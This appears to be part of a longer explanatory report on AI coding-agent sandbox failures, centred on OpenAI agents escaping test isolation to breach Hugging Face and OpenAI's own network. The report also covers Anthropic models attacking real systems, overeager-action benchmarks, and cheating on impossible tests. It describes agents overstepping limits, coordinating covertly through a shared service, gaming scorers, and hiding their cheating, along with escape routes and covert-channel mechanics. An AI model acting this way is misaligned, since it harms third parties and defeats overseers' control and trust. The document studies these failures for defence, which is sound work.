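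The package service was connected to both the containers and the internet, so a flaw in it could compromise both the network limit and the separation between agents. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless called the sandbox "a highly isolated environment" in its first disclosure on 21 July.

### Early signs from May

The trouble began during ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get the package service to fetch them, but left a file in the service. Four days later, an agent working on a different task left a note there asking other agents for a file it lacked. More agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login to the service.

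By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through the package service. In late June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of it. OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at three points before the attack on Hugging Face:

| Date | What staff found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages, and some agents had forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response didn't learn how significant this was |
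| 27 June | ExploitGym agents were scanning the research network and using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed under the agents' activity, and agents had administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new tasks and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control |

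Security tests resumed on 7 July.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service on 8 July and had a new message board there the same day. Removing the shared login had not closed the channel, because the service still accepted some requests without a login.

On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines that hosted their containers. One agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent got out through the package service instead.

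OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were often impossible.

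On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing system to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They took credentials for the company's cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered public models or datasets, and the company's published software was clean. The agents also used accounts on four other services. One was a test application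 belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that its own isolation had held.

### The breach inside OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI's research network in a separate series of actions. On 13 July, they stole the key that the package service used to sign its logins. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found this key in files the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

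That day, agents also escaped from one of the package service's containers by exploiting a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, which the container shared with its host. They then took control of a research cluster and read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores credentials. They also created public entry points that may have exposed part of the research network to the internet. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products.

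### How the two companies discovered it

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a security system that uses a language model to sort warnings. Its staff used other AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. When the company announced the breach on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not whose it was.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs after an alert about unusual use of the package service's credentials. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) points to this detail as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.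 OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the main attack ended.

### "No internet" meant no direct connection

The containers had no direct internet connection, but they could reach the package service, and the package service could reach the internet. Let D be the set of permitted direct connections, and D⁺ the set that also includes every indirect connection made by following one link after another. Then

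(container, internet) is not in D, but it is in D⁺

This chain was harmless in normal use because the service was supposed to fetch only packages, but a flaw let agents choose other destinations. If agents can find unknown flaws, a designer has to assume that they may gain use of every connection available to the services they can reach. An allowlist entry can therefore give agents access to more than the service's intended functions.

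The network limit held on 9 July even though the agent had taken over its virtual machine, because OpenAI enforced the limit outside that machine. But the package service supplied software, provided a route to the internet and ran on a server inside the research network. An agent that controlled it could get around the network limit and attack other machines from there.

The limits on the network and on contact between agents could fail together, as could two sandboxes that rely on the same faulty kernel. If each limit had a 1% chance of failing (an invented figure) and the failures were independent, both would fail in one case in 10,000. If one faulty service defeated both limits, they would fail together in one case in 100.

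### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have known for decades that shared services weaken isolation. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to any program except the one that called it. *Confinement* (Hook, 2007) describes one of the simplest leaks, in which a service with memory collects data and keeps it until its owner next calls it.

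OpenAI's package service had such a memory, so two agents could communicate without any connection between their containers:

1. Agent A changes something in the service.
2. The service keeps the change.
3. Agent B looks at the service and sees it.

Anything that one program can change and another can observe is a possible channel. If the second program can distinguish k states of a service they share, it can learn up to log₂ k bits from each observation. Two states are enough to send a yes or no, and a service that stores files can carry whole documents. Even normal use can reveal information, and some of the agents in Wijk and colleagues' study discovered the others from traces of their package downloads.

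Lampson considered total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, but that is impractical for most work. The alternative is to confine any untrusted program it calls as well. OpenAI could have done this by applying the containers' limits to the package service too, or by giving each container its own read-only copy of the packages it needed. A read-only copy would remove the message board, although containers on the same machine might still signal to each other more slowly, for example by affecting the machine's speed.

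Lampson also warned that a leak of confidential data generally leaves no sign. OpenAI did get signs, but the July crash came from the volume of activity. A few agents generating less activity might have used the same channel for much longer.

### Why the early alerts didn't stop the attack

Each response dealt with only part of the problem. In June, responders knew about the message board and the route into the network but let the run continue. In July, a team repaired the service without knowing how important the messages were. Together, the reports from May, June and July would have shown agents repeatedly using the same service to escape the same limits.

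OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response. The connection is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't report how many unrelated alerts its staff were handling. But the decision to continue in June is hard to defend on those grounds, because responders had already traced the activity to the test.

### The redesign

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report describe changes that correspond closely to the faults:

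| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| "No internet" covered only direct connections | High-risk code may not reach the internet even through another service, except for a web cache that certain tasks need |
| Sandboxes shared a service and a login | OpenAI removed the package service from the research containers, and is isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services |
| Control of one part opened a way to the next | High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with one layer of network limits at the sandbox and an independent one at the cluster |
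| Testing had missed flaws that agents could combine | OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack the research environment regularly and look for gaps |
| Nobody connected the early alerts | New rules will specify which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve its restart |

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

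Virtual machines alone would not have prevented that breach. The agents had already taken over two virtual machines, and a direct attempt to connect still failed. Removing the package service and adding a second network layer address the route the agents used to get out. Virtual machines are more relevant to the escape of 19 July, which relied on a kernel shared with the host.

The web cache needs particular care because it is still a shared opening to the web. It was meant to give agents controlled access to web content, but in May they used the version then in place to create their own relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI now applies the new network controls to the cache as well, but has published no test of whether the redesigned environment contains agents. OpenAI acknowledges that the tighter limits slow its research, and a container without a package service needs its software installed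 in advance.

### How far the case applies to other coding agents

The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards, including the harness and prompt that sharply reduced such attacks in a later test. The agents' tasks required them to find and exploit security flaws, which an agent repairing auth.ts is not asked to do. An internal prototype model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, carried out most of the attack.

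The case is still relevant despite these differences. The message board began with a missing file, not a hacking exercise. OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, and agents running that model with reduced safeguards also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private test data into a public dataset.

The number of agents also mattered. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of the total. But once one agent had found a way out, others could reuse it. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90% joined in. A developer who runs one agent on a laptop faces a much smaller risk of this kind than a company that runs thousands that share a service.

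Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at its offices and did not review the breach of OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without telling readers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore can't check how clearly OpenAI told the agents where to stop.

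### Similar incidents at other laboratories

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems, in six of those runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but the harm was serious:

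- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. It continued even after recognising that the system was real.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It used credentials stolen from one of them, at a security company, to get further into that company's infrastructure.
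- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, left the machines with open internet access. Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they had none. These models had no boundary to break through, whereas the agents at OpenAI got around one that existed. The effect on the victims was similar, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

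Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It admitted relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Its outside testers must now verify that configuration before each evaluation. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's own service, and the keys for that service should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as claims about the environment that may prove false. Anthropic's review of its internal tests found no case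 of a model breaking through its sandbox to forbidden outside systems. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Anthropic also describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a security test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so this was not a sandbox escape.

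An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, escaped a restricted environment in spring 2026 during a test that instructed it to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), which cites Anthropic's safety documentation. It then emailed a researcher and posted details online about what it had done.

### The European Commission's inquiries

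In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, adds that the office had found that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient. The Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company by 6 December 2026.

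A Commission spokesperson said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research activities and both companies' models were being tested. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but that lawyers dispute this reading of the Act.

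## How do sandbox failures differ from poor performance?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and many of them had tasks they couldn't solve. The agents' work and OpenAI's sandbox failed for different reasons and need different fixes.

### One request, five outcomes

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clear out old build files". A compiler or similar tool produces these files from source code, and they pile up with each new version. The sandbox lets the agent delete files only inside the project folder.

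| Outcome | What failed | Who would notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes only one of three old build folders | The agent's work | The developer, when the disk is still full | Ask again, or use a better model or scaffolding |
| The agent deletes a folder in the project with the only copy of a released version | The agent's judgement of what the request covered | Perhaps nobody until someone needs that version | Restore a backup, if one exists, and state the limits next time |
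| The agent tries to delete another project's files, and the sandbox refuses | The agent's judgement, but the sandbox worked | The agent at once, the developer only if the refusal appears in a log | Nothing to restore, but worth asking why the agent tried |
| The sandbox stops the agent from emptying the build tool's cache in the home folder, which the developer wanted emptied | The sandbox's rules, which are too tight | The agent at once, and the developer when the job stays unfinished | Make that one folder writable |
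| A link in the project leads to another project's files, and a fault in the sandbox lets the agent delete them | The sandbox | Possibly nobody, because the command reports success | Stop the agent, find out what else it reached, restore the files and fix the fault |

Deleting too little is a performance failure because the agent stayed within its limits, whereas deleting the other project's files is a sandbox failure because the sandbox was meant to make that impossible. The lost release is harder to classify. It was poor performance if the agent mistook the release for an old build, but an overeager action if the request never covered that folder. The developer may not be able to tell which from the log, and loses the same files either way. Git is usually set to ignore build files, so the developer usually can't recover them from the project's history.

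The refused deletion and the blocked cache produce the same error message. In both cases a program tried to delete a file outside the project folder, and only the developer's request shows which attempt was a mistake and which was part of the job. A log full of refusals is therefore weak evidence that an agent is misbehaving. In *Truthgate*, a study of Claude models on coding tasks, Ghosh (2026) found that 5 of 202 honest runs tried to reach the network even though the sandbox had none. Some of these agents were only trying to install a common maths package.

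### Retry or investigate

Performance failures are frequent and usually visible. Even good coding agents fail a sizeable share of benchmark tasks. A developer who finds two leftover build folders loses a few minutes, and retrying takes little effort and often works.

Trying again after a sandbox failure could repeat the damage. The loss also has no obvious limit, since it depends on what lay beyond the boundary and how far the agent got. The right response is to investigate, assuming from the start that the agent may have reached more than anyone has noticed. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity in its research systems. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

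The lost release has features of both. The sandbox limits the loss to one folder, but that doesn't help much if the folder holds the only copy of something valuable. The loss may be permanent and go unnoticed for months.

A sandbox failure can look like good work. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original program. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the hidden original into its answer and was rewarded. The average score went up because the boundary had failed, so a developer who watched only the score would have concluded that the model was improving.

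### Mistakes in the rules and faults in enforcement

An unwanted effect can get past a sandbox because someone wrote the wrong rule or because the software didn't enforce the right one. The following sets separate these cases from overeager actions:

- A: the effects that the user's request authorises
- I: the effects that the sandbox's designers intend to allow
- W: the effects that its written rules allow
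- B: the effects that it actually lets through

If an effect is in W but not in I, the rules are wrong. If it is in B but not in W, enforcement is faulty. Both are sandbox failures. An overeager action is in I but not in A, while the blocked cache is in A but not in B.

In the theft of files from Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own API, the sandbox enforced its rules correctly, but those rules allowed more than the designers intended. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The designers never meant to let a stranger collect the user's files. Testing the proxy against its own allowlist would not have found the problem, because somebody had to compare the list with its purpose.

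### Overeager actions on harmless requests

Qu and colleagues' benchmark in *Overeager Coding Agents* measures actions that the sandbox permits but the request doesn't authorise. In the opening example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two belong to the project, two are rubbish, and the fifth is a backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. Three of the four coding agents tested also deleted the backup.

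The benchmark has 500 scenarios covering 24 kinds of overreach, such as deleting too much, collecting passwords and disabling security checks. Each scenario contains traps, which are automatic checks for specific out-of-scope actions. Qu and colleagues ran scripted cautious, moderate and overeager agents on each scenario. They kept a scenario only if the cautious script set off fewer traps than the overeager one. They then tested 15 combinations of four coding agents and six models, in about 7,500 runs. They recorded the agents' use of built-in tools as well as their shell commands, and compared the files before and after each run, to catch actions that never pass through the shell.

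Building the benchmark showed that the wording of a request could hide the behaviour being measured. Each of 76 scenarios had two versions, identical except that only one stated what the agent was allowed to touch. With that statement, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 never overstepped. Without it, the agent overstepped in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%). The rate also rose with two other models, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test that spells out the limits therefore mostly measures whether an agent follows explicit instructions. Real users rarely state the limits, so the agent has to infer them.

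The jump from 0.0% to 17.1% probably overstates the general effect. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand. In the full benchmark, where they also varied four other features of each scenario, the gap for the same agent and model shrank to 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was also unstable: it overstepped in 21.1% of runs in one round and 6.6% in another. The direction of the effect still agrees with Yang and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, in which agents with explicit limits stayed within them.

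The choice of agent software made a larger difference in the full benchmark. The table shows the share of runs with an overeager action for the three models that all four agents used.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
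| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands' tendency to ask before continuing. OpenHands still completed slightly more tasks than the others, although the comparison leaves out its runs that timed out.

Qu and colleagues tested the agents without a reviewer such as auto mode, so these rates don't describe Claude Code as most people now use it. The automatic checks were also somewhat too strict. When people re-examined 50 runs, they agreed with the checks on 19 of the 25 flagged runs and found none that the checks had missed. All six disagreements involved the same kind of scenario.

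### SNARE and the reversed ranking

*SNARE*, the later study by Qu and colleagues, found overeager actions in 19.51% of runs and traced 56% of the variation to the agent software and 21% to the model. The remaining 23% came from the interaction between the two, meaning that the software's effect depends on the model it runs. GLM-5, for example, overstepped in 8.0% of runs in Claude Code but 57.2% in OpenHands. Adding a typical score for the software to a typical score for the model would not predict that gap, so a company has to test the exact combination it plans to use.

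OpenHands, the most restrained agent in the earlier benchmark, was the worst in SNARE, with an average rate of 36.16%. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate went from 1.1% to 42.8%. Several differences between the benchmarks could explain this. SNARE steers its runs towards trouble, and it counts any file that an agent adds or removes without being asked, even if the user would have accepted the change. Qu and colleagues didn't separate these effects. Both studies support the claim that the software around a model matters a great deal, but the safest software differed between them.

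### Why overeager actions are a separate problem

An agent that deletes a password backup while tidying up files may still be competent. It removes the rubbish as requested, and an ordinary benchmark would record a success. Its error was misjudging what it was allowed to delete, so making it better at finding and deleting files wouldn't help.

The sandbox hasn't failed either, because an agent that tidies a folder needs permission to delete files there. Qu and colleagues place the PocketOS deletion in this group, along with a 2025 incident in which an agent from Replit, an online coding service, destroyed more than 1,200 records.

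The useful fixes bring the agent's permissions closer to what the request authorises. The developer can name the folders to clear, or share the others as read-only. A reviewer can compare each deletion with the request, and a file system such as YoloFS can hold back the changes until the developer accepts them. In terms of the sets above, sharing a folder as read-only makes I smaller, and a clearer request helps the agent recognise A.

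### Why a better model can strain the sandbox

A better model should leave fewer build folders behind and confuse fewer releases with old builds. But as Anthropic has observed of its own models, greater ability also makes a model better at finding routes around restrictions. The number of breaches a company should expect is

runs × share of runs that test the boundary × chance that a test finds a gap

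A better model may test the sandbox boundary less often but get through more often when it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak model tests the boundary in 50 of 1,000 runs and gets through once in 1,000 attempts. The expected number of breaches is 0.05 per 1,000 runs. If a stronger model tests the boundary in only 10 of 1,000 runs but gets through once in 20 attempts, the expected number is 0.5, ten times as many. A company that counted only the attempts in its log would see an 80% drop and could conclude that the risk had fallen.

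Training can also make sandbox failures more common. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. It received a reward, which can reinforce such behaviour, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during training.

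More capable models don't always break more rules. When Ghosh gave three Claude 5.5 models coding tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, the mid-sized Sonnet cheated in 21.7% of attempts, compared with 2.8% for the larger Opus and 1.7% for the smaller Haiku. How often a model breaks rules depends on its training and instructions as well as its skill, so a company has to measure the rate again for each new model.

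### How an unsolvable task can lead to a breach

One of the five outcomes can also lead to another. If the sandbox blocks the cache that the developer wanted emptied, a persistent agent may look for another way to empty it. Most of its attempts will fail, but it may find the faulty link. So an overly tight rule that looks like a minor inconvenience can increase the chance of a sandbox failure.

OpenAI's evaluation shows the same connection on a large scale. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, in OpenAI's tests. Yet those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. If agents had discussed every task equally often, the share would have been about 22%. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

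(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents also work longer on hard tasks. OpenAI found that agents joined the message board more often when they were allowed more reasoning. The figures can't separate the effect of an impossible task from that of extra time, but each unsolved task probably gave an agent a reason to look elsewhere and the time to do it.

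The quality of the tasks affects safety as well as performance. A missing file lowers one agent's score, but when thousands of agents share a sandbox, a few missing files can lead agents to look for a way out. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks during training, but says that unstable systems and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task has an intended solution.

### Would reporting a task as impossible help?

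The 206 tasks in the ImpossibleBench benchmark have tests that contradict the instructions. *EPISTEME* (2026) describes reporting the faulty test as the right response. Any solution that passes such a test must be a cheat, so researchers can count cheating without guessing at the agent's motives.

In a pilot with a small model, Ghosh used a prompt that prohibited agents from changing the tests and added, "If the tests cannot all pass, say so." The agent reported failure in all 12 runs. When Ghosh removed that sentence, the agent said the job was done in 4 of 12 runs, though in all four it admitted that a test was at fault or that it had worked around the test. The result is encouraging, but the difference could be due to chance, and Ghosh had also put extra pressure on the agent in half of the runs in the second group.

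A larger experiment with Sonnet 5.5 used 60 impossible tasks and added a single sentence to the prompt:

| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Don't write code that only satisfies the tests | 1 of 60 |

Sonnet solved the ordinary versions of the tasks about as often as before. These sentences show that a short instruction can make a large difference to a capable model. They discouraged cheating without offering an alternative, so we can't tell from them how much a reporting option would add.

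Asking for a report at the end also works, in a limited way. When Ghosh did so, the agents admitted cheating in all 55 runs where it had occurred. Without the request, Sonnet and Opus didn't mention their cheating in any of 52 runs. A required report would let a developer reject a dishonest fix, but it can't undo a break-in that has already happened. The invitation also needs to come early, because in 16 of the 55 runs the agent cheated in its first version of the code, before running any tests.

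For the agents in OpenAI's evaluation, a reporting option might not have been enough. Wijk and colleagues found that many of them were already confident that their task was impossible. What they wanted was a passing score. Suppose a correct report earns credit r, a passing solution earns 1, and cheating succeeds with probability q and otherwise earns nothing. An agent that cares only about its score gains more from reporting than from cheating only if

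r > q

An agent always has some reason to cheat if a report earns nothing. But if every report earns credit, the agent does better to give up on any task it has less than an r chance of solving. The developer therefore has to reward only correct reports, which requires knowing which tasks are impossible. Mixing in some tasks with known answers, as ImpossibleBench allows, would help with that.

In everyday work, the user can usually judge an agent's report of a blocked action directly. If the agent writes that it can't empty the cache because the sandbox blocks the folder, the user can allow access or keep the folder blocked. The report lets someone with the right authority resolve the conflict between the task and the rules, but the sandbox must still enforce those rules when the agent reports nothing.

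### How researchers measure each kind

Each problem needs its own test, and good results on one can hide another.

| Problem | Test | Result | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor performance | Run many tasks and score the finished work | Share of tasks solved | Damage done along the way |
| Overeager action | Put traps in harmless tasks | Share of runs that set off a trap | Limits that nobody listed beforehand |
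| Rules too tight | Run the same tasks with and without the limits | Drop in the share solved | Work unlike the test tasks |
| Mistake in the rules | Compare the rules with their purpose | A list of unintended permissions | Anything the reviewer doesn't think of |
| Fault in enforcement | Attack the sandbox | A working escape, or none | Attacks that nobody tried |

A performance score becomes more precise as researchers run more tasks. A low rate of sandbox failure is much harder to establish. If n independent runs produce no breach, the true rate could still be as high as about

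3 ÷ n

with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one run in 10,000 leads to a breach, a company would need about 30,000 runs without one. Anthropic's review of its security tests, described earlier, found unauthorised access to real systems in about one run in 23,500. If such runs were spread evenly, a trial of 1,000 would have had only a 4% chance of including even one. A long clean record also applies only to agents that behave like those in the test, and an attacker or a new model may not.

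Sandbox developers therefore check that the sandbox refuses what its rules forbid, feed malformed input to its components and hire specialists to attack it, rather than relying on ordinary use to reveal failures. Some researchers also use benchmarks that measure whether AI agents can escape deliberately weakened environments. Besides the regular automated attacks described earlier, OpenAI is equipping its research systems with decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. Tests need to be repeated because a small configuration change can open a gap in a sandbox that passed before.

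### Coding agents at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest in which security researchers win money for demonstrating unknown flaws in widely used software. Its organiser, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), added coding agents as a category in Berlin in May 2026. Under the rules in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), a contestant has to exploit a flaw in the agent through something the contestant controls, such as a web page or a code project, and the attack has to fit a common use of a coding agent.

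The rules exclude tricks that make a model produce forbidden text without crossing a security boundary, and flaws that work only when the user has turned off the permission checks. They also exclude misleading displays unless they concern permission prompts, which suggests that the organisers treat those prompts as part of the security boundary. An agent that deletes a wanted release while cleaning up would not qualify, however serious the mistake.

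All three target products had flaws. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, one entry won $40,000 with a single bug in OpenAI's Codex, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that others had already reported to the companies. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) attributes the weaknesses to developer tools with too much power and to misplaced trust between agents and users.

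In a separate category for containers and microVMs, an attack had to start inside the isolated environment and run code on the host. ZDI offered $100,000 for such an escape from Firecracker. The two categories test different things, because an attacker may be able to take over a coding agent without attacking the virtual machine, and a secure virtual machine doesn't prevent misuse of the files inside it.

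The contest gives strong evidence that particular flaws exist, because each winner has to demonstrate one. It doesn't give a failure rate, and a product may survive because it attracted fewer or less able contestants. It also provides no evidence about the many users who turn the permission checks off. ZDI kept the same scope for its next contest, in Ireland.

### What nobody has compared

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reviewed 39 papers published between 2023 and 2026 and found no test that shows whether a developer who can add only one more defence should choose stronger isolation or narrower permissions. Five papers proposed ways to isolate agents and six proposed ways to control their access, but none compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark. The researchers mostly tested their defences against attacks they had designed themselves, so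 their success rates aren't comparable.

Later work has begun to fill this gap. Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH, which tracks the data behind each action, with three sandboxes on the same tasks and attacks. But they built one of the systems and chose the attacks, so an independent test is still missing.

The review also found that nobody had studied mistakes by the people who write the rules. Every access-control system it covers takes the policy as correct and deals only with enforcing it. Mistakes in setting the rules led to several of the incidents described earlier, which perfect enforcement would not have prevented. Anthropic allowed a domain without considering everything it could be used for, PocketOS kept a token with far more power than anyone there realised, and a misunderstanding left test machines connected to the internet.

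The review found a similar gap for overeager actions, with one paper that measured them and no access-control paper that tried to prevent them. The review suggests replaying the recorded actions from Qu and colleagues' benchmark through existing permission systems to see how many they would block. This test would take little work because the recordings already exist, and it would show how much of the problem narrower permissions can solve.

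Some of the work the review describes as missing may exist, because its author searched by following leads rather than exhaustively, and eight of its 17 categories contain only one paper. To study mistakes in the rules, the review proposes collecting access policies that developers have written and counting the errors, as researchers have already done for command denylists.
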